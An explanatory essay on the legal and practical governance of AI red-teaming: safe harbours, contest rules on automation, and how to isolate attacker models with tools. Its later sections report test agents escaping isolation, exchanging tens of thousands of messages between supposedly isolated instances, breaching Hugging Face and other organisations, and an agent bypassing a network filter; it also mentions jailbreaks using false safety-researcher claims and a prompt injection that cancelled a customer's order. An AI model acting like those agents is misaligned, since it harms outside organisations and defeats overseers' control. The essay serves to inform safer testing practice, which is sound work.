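In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, announced standard terms for AI research. They are meant to give researchers clear authorisation and legal protection when they test AI systems in good faith. CyberScoop reports that the terms build on HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research and extend to AI safety and unintended behaviour. The wider coverage matters for red-teamers whose findings aren't conventional security flaws.

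HackerOne can't give up another company's right to sue, so the terms protect a researcher only against organisations that adopt them. A tester still has to check each programme, which is a large job. The *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) by pwnkit, an automated security testing project, found 590 programmes visible to a researcher's account and retrieved the full record of each, including whether it offered a safe harbour. pwnkit concludes that an automated tester must now find a flaw, obey a written conduct policy and avoid spoiling the programme for the next researcher. None of the published papers pwnkit had read on such agents dealt with any of these constraints.

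HackerOne notes in its guidance on safe harbours that privacy laws can leave it unclear what counts as a reportable data breach. If a tester makes an agent reveal a customer's record, a prior written statement authorising such tests may also help the company distinguish the test from a breach.

Critics of safe harbours worry that bad actors will use them for protection. Evidence on jailbreaks gives this worry some support, since falsely claiming to be a safety researcher was among the most successful disguises in the Llama Scout test. But a model has to respond to the claim immediately, while a company applying a safe harbour can look at what the person did. HackerOne, for example, excludes research carried out for extortion and tells researchers to ask before doing anything borderline.

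The legal promise therefore gives little protection to someone who sells a jailbreak or uses it to steal data. It is harder to judge someone whom the company catches partway through and who says they were about to report everything. Companies could ask testers to register their plans beforehand and keep complete logs. Keeping logs is easy in automated testing, because the program can save every prompt and answer.

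The objection is stronger against the technical promise. An account that the company won't suspend would be useful to a criminal, and a person could pass a university's checks and misuse the account later. A provider can limit the damage by continuing to filter dangerous answers and promising only not to ban the tester for trying. Refusing all such promises also does harm, mostly to honest testers, because a criminal can open another account under a false name, while a researcher working under their own name can't do so without breaking more rules.

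Longpre and colleagues returned to the subject in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which deals with what happens after someone finds a flaw. They propose a standard report form, rules of conduct for researchers, and a coordination centre that would pass each report to everyone affected. They also want developers to run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and include a safe harbour.

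The centre would be useful because an attack reported to one company may also work on other companies' models, as many did in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues. The finder may not be allowed to warn those companies if the bounty comes with a non-disclosure agreement.

A coordination centre would also have to handle a large number of findings. At five minutes each, the 573 findings from the Llama Scout run would take about 48 hours to check, and many of them were different attacks that reached the same goal. A tester could reduce this load by grouping findings that share a cause before reporting them, but this requires a person who understands why the attacks worked. The proposal leaves open who would pay for the centre, and a developer could receive its reports without acting on them.

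### Legal protection and legal duties

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US federal law against computer break-ins. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research, a policy that CyberScoop describes as a model for HackerOne's AI terms. The policy applies only to federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue a tester or close their account. A court could also decide that a search for biased answers isn't security research.

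Copyright law is a second source of risk. Section 1201 of the US copyright statute forbids bypassing digital locks on protected works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. An exemption for security research already existed before the 2024 round. In that round, supporters asked for another to cover research into bias and other failings of generative AI.

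The Copyright Office advised against the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian agreed. The Office accepted that such research matters, but found that the obstacles researchers had described came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, for example by suspending accounts, and not from the ban on bypassing digital locks. An exemption would have left those obstacles in place.

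The decision does not establish that jailbreaking an AI model is illegal, though it is sometimes read that way. The Office refused to grant a defence that it thought would not solve the problem. Whether a particular adversarial prompt bypasses a lock in the legal sense remains a separate question. In practice, most testers need a promise from the provider, because copyright law does not give them access or keep their accounts open.

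Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this category. The duty has applied since August 2025. The Act doesn't require outside testers, because its technical documentation rules allow providers to describe internal testing, external testing or both. It also doesn't specify how much of the testing people should do and how much they may automate.

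The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk. They are exempt if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator.

The Code also contains a safe harbour. After a model's release, signatories give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access for testing, again except for similarly safe models. They agree not to retaliate against these evaluators by legal or technical means. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by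 no more than 30 business days.

This comes close to the two promises that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but it covers only evaluators whom a company has admitted under its own published criteria, not outsiders with ordinary accounts. An evaluator who plans to use an attacker model should also agree on a request rate in advance, so that nobody mistakes heavy traffic for deliberate disruption.

### Automation in red-teaming contests

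Contests avoid most of these uncertainties, because the organiser owns the test environment and tells entrants what they may attack. The AI security company Gray Swan runs the Arena, which hosted the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. In October 2026 it relaunched the Arena with a $300,000 contest in indirect prompt injection, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI are paying for the prizes.

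The Arena's earlier rules, in force in June 2025, prohibited automated tools, scripts and bots for generating or submitting jailbreaks anywhere on the platform, and required participants to write every submission manually. Gray Swan gave fairness and authenticity as its reasons. Its *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, held that spring with prizes of $171,800, had the same ban for the same reasons.

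The prize structure helps explain the concern about fairness. In the spring contest, part of the money was shared equally among all successful attacks, and speed decided ties on the leaderboards. Each participant could claim only one success for each combination of model and forbidden behaviour. Even so, a participant using a program could have worked through the combinations much faster than someone working by hand, reducing the share left for everyone who kept to the rules.

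Whether participants write their own attacks matters for research. NIST, the US standards agency, values these contests because participants compete to develop new attacks, which shows how AI systems hold up against determined opponents. Researchers also use the results to measure human ability, as OpenAI did when it compared GPT-Red with participants in the competition studied by Dziemian and colleagues. If some of those participants had an AI model write their attacks, OpenAI was partly comparing one model with another.

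Such a ban is hard to enforce. An organiser may catch a script by its timing but, as with the Crucible data, can't easily spot a prompt pasted in from a chatbot. Even very high activity is weak evidence of automation. The 50 most active participants in that competition did about 88% of the work. If that means 88% of the attempts, each of them averaged about 340 a day over the two main weeks. A script could make that many attempts in minutes, but a person could also make them by sending 26 texts a day to all 13 models.

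Gray Swan has allowed AI agents where they were the subject of the contest. Its *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025) offered $100,000 for breaking into practice computer networks, and participants could use coding agents. The organisers wanted to find out where agents improve on unaided hackers and where people are still needed. They limited attacks to designated infrastructure and excluded Gray Swan's own systems.

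Kahn reports that in the relaunched Arena, a human participant has to drive each AI agent being tested. If a participant ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't, Gray Swan bars them from this contest and later ones. As Kahn describes it, the rule makes a person answerable for an agent's actions but doesn't settle whether that person may ask a model to write the attack. An entrant would need to check with Gray Swan first.

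Gray Swan's public contest uses models with their safeguards on. The company also runs private contests for AI developers, sometimes with the safeguards removed, and only vetted people who sign non-disclosure agreements can take part. It builds simulated environments for all its tests. Its staff and outside testers try to escape from these environments, and it monitors the agents for signs of a break-out.

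Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, because setting up attacks on agents takes more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. The new Arena has beginner challenges that stay open between contests and certificates for completing training, and top performers can earn an invitation to paid work. Fredrikson has a commercial interest in a steady supply of testers, but the Arena also gives beginners clear permission to practise, which a provider's terms of use rarely do.

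### When agents under test reached outside organisations

Gray Swan's precautions guard against the kind of escape that had already happened elsewhere earlier in 2026, when agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside organisations during tests. Those incidents show what can happen when an attacking model has tools and a route to the internet, but the tests measured hacking ability rather than the ability to write adversarial prompts, so they don't show that a jailbreak generator is likely to do the same.

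OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were the likely attackers. By then Hugging Face had made the attack public.

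Ten days after OpenAI's discovery, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured evaluations, the earliest of which was in April. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Months could therefore pass between an agent leaving its test environment and the public learning of it.

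OpenAI and Anthropic both responded first by pausing some of their work. Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

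Even after the pauses, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The agent did far less harm than those in July, but OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. That month Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. These evaluators could notice an escape sooner than the company's own staff if they can see the logs while a test is running.

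### What an attacker model with tools needs

An attacker model that can only send text to a chatbot poses a limited risk during the test, though it may draw out harmful answers that the tester has to store safely. If the model also has a browser, a command line or an email account, it can affect people who never agreed to take part. A target agent with real tools can also affect them, because a successful prompt injection makes it use those tools.

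Suppose a travel company wants to test its booking agent with an attacker model, and the agent runs on a model supplied by another developer. The company first needs written authorisation from everyone whose systems the test will involve. It can authorise attacks on its own agent, but the supplier has to permit adversarial prompts against the underlying model. Neither can give permission on behalf of a hotel whose website the agent uses. OpenAI's bounty similarly requires tests of agents connected to outside tools to comply with the terms of the companies that provide those tools.

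The document should name the systems that the attacker model may contact, the accounts it may use, the dates of the test and the maximum rate of requests. A general statement that the company welcomes research would not give a program specific limits to follow. The document should also take customers into account. *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that when GPT-Red attacked the vending machine in OpenAI's office, one of its three goals was to cancel another customer's order. The owners knew about the test, but a customer whose order was cancelled might not have.

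The travel company would isolate the test by using a copy of its agent, with invented bookings, a false inbox and no working payment card. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed used the same approach. In many scenarios, a language model imitated the responses of the agent's tools, or the software returned prepared ones, so a hijacked agent could do no real damage. The network should block every address that isn't on the authorised list, because an agent can misread or disregard an instruction to stay within that list.

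In July, OpenAI believed its agents were isolated, so someone also has to check that the barrier works. Gray Swan has people try to escape before a contest opens, which is a sensible precedent. A simulation misses some flaws because the real booking system may behave differently from the copy. If the company then moves to the live system, as OpenAI did with the vending machine, it should start with a few attempts whose effects it can reverse.

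The third requirement is a stop rule, set before the test and enforced by software. The travel company might end the run if either agent tries to reach an address off the list, a real customer's details appear anywhere, or the attacker model has made 5,000 attempts. The rule should be automated because, at the Llama Scout rate of 43 attempts a minute, almost 1,300 would take place between a supervisor's half-hourly checks. The software should shut down both agents and save the logs, because the company may need them to work out whether anything leaked.

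One named person has to be responsible for the run, with the authority to end it and the phone numbers of everyone the run might affect. That person can't be expected to read everything, since the 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged would take about 194 hours to read at ten seconds each. Software has to pick out what needs attention, and the person has to know enough about attacks to tell harmless odd behavior from the start of an escape.

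Gray Swan's rule gives participants a reason to keep watching, because they lose their place in the contest if they don't. An employee may have a reason not to, because stopping a run delays a product. The travel company's authorisation could address this by letting the responsible person stop the test without asking anyone, and allowing only someone outside the product team to restart it.
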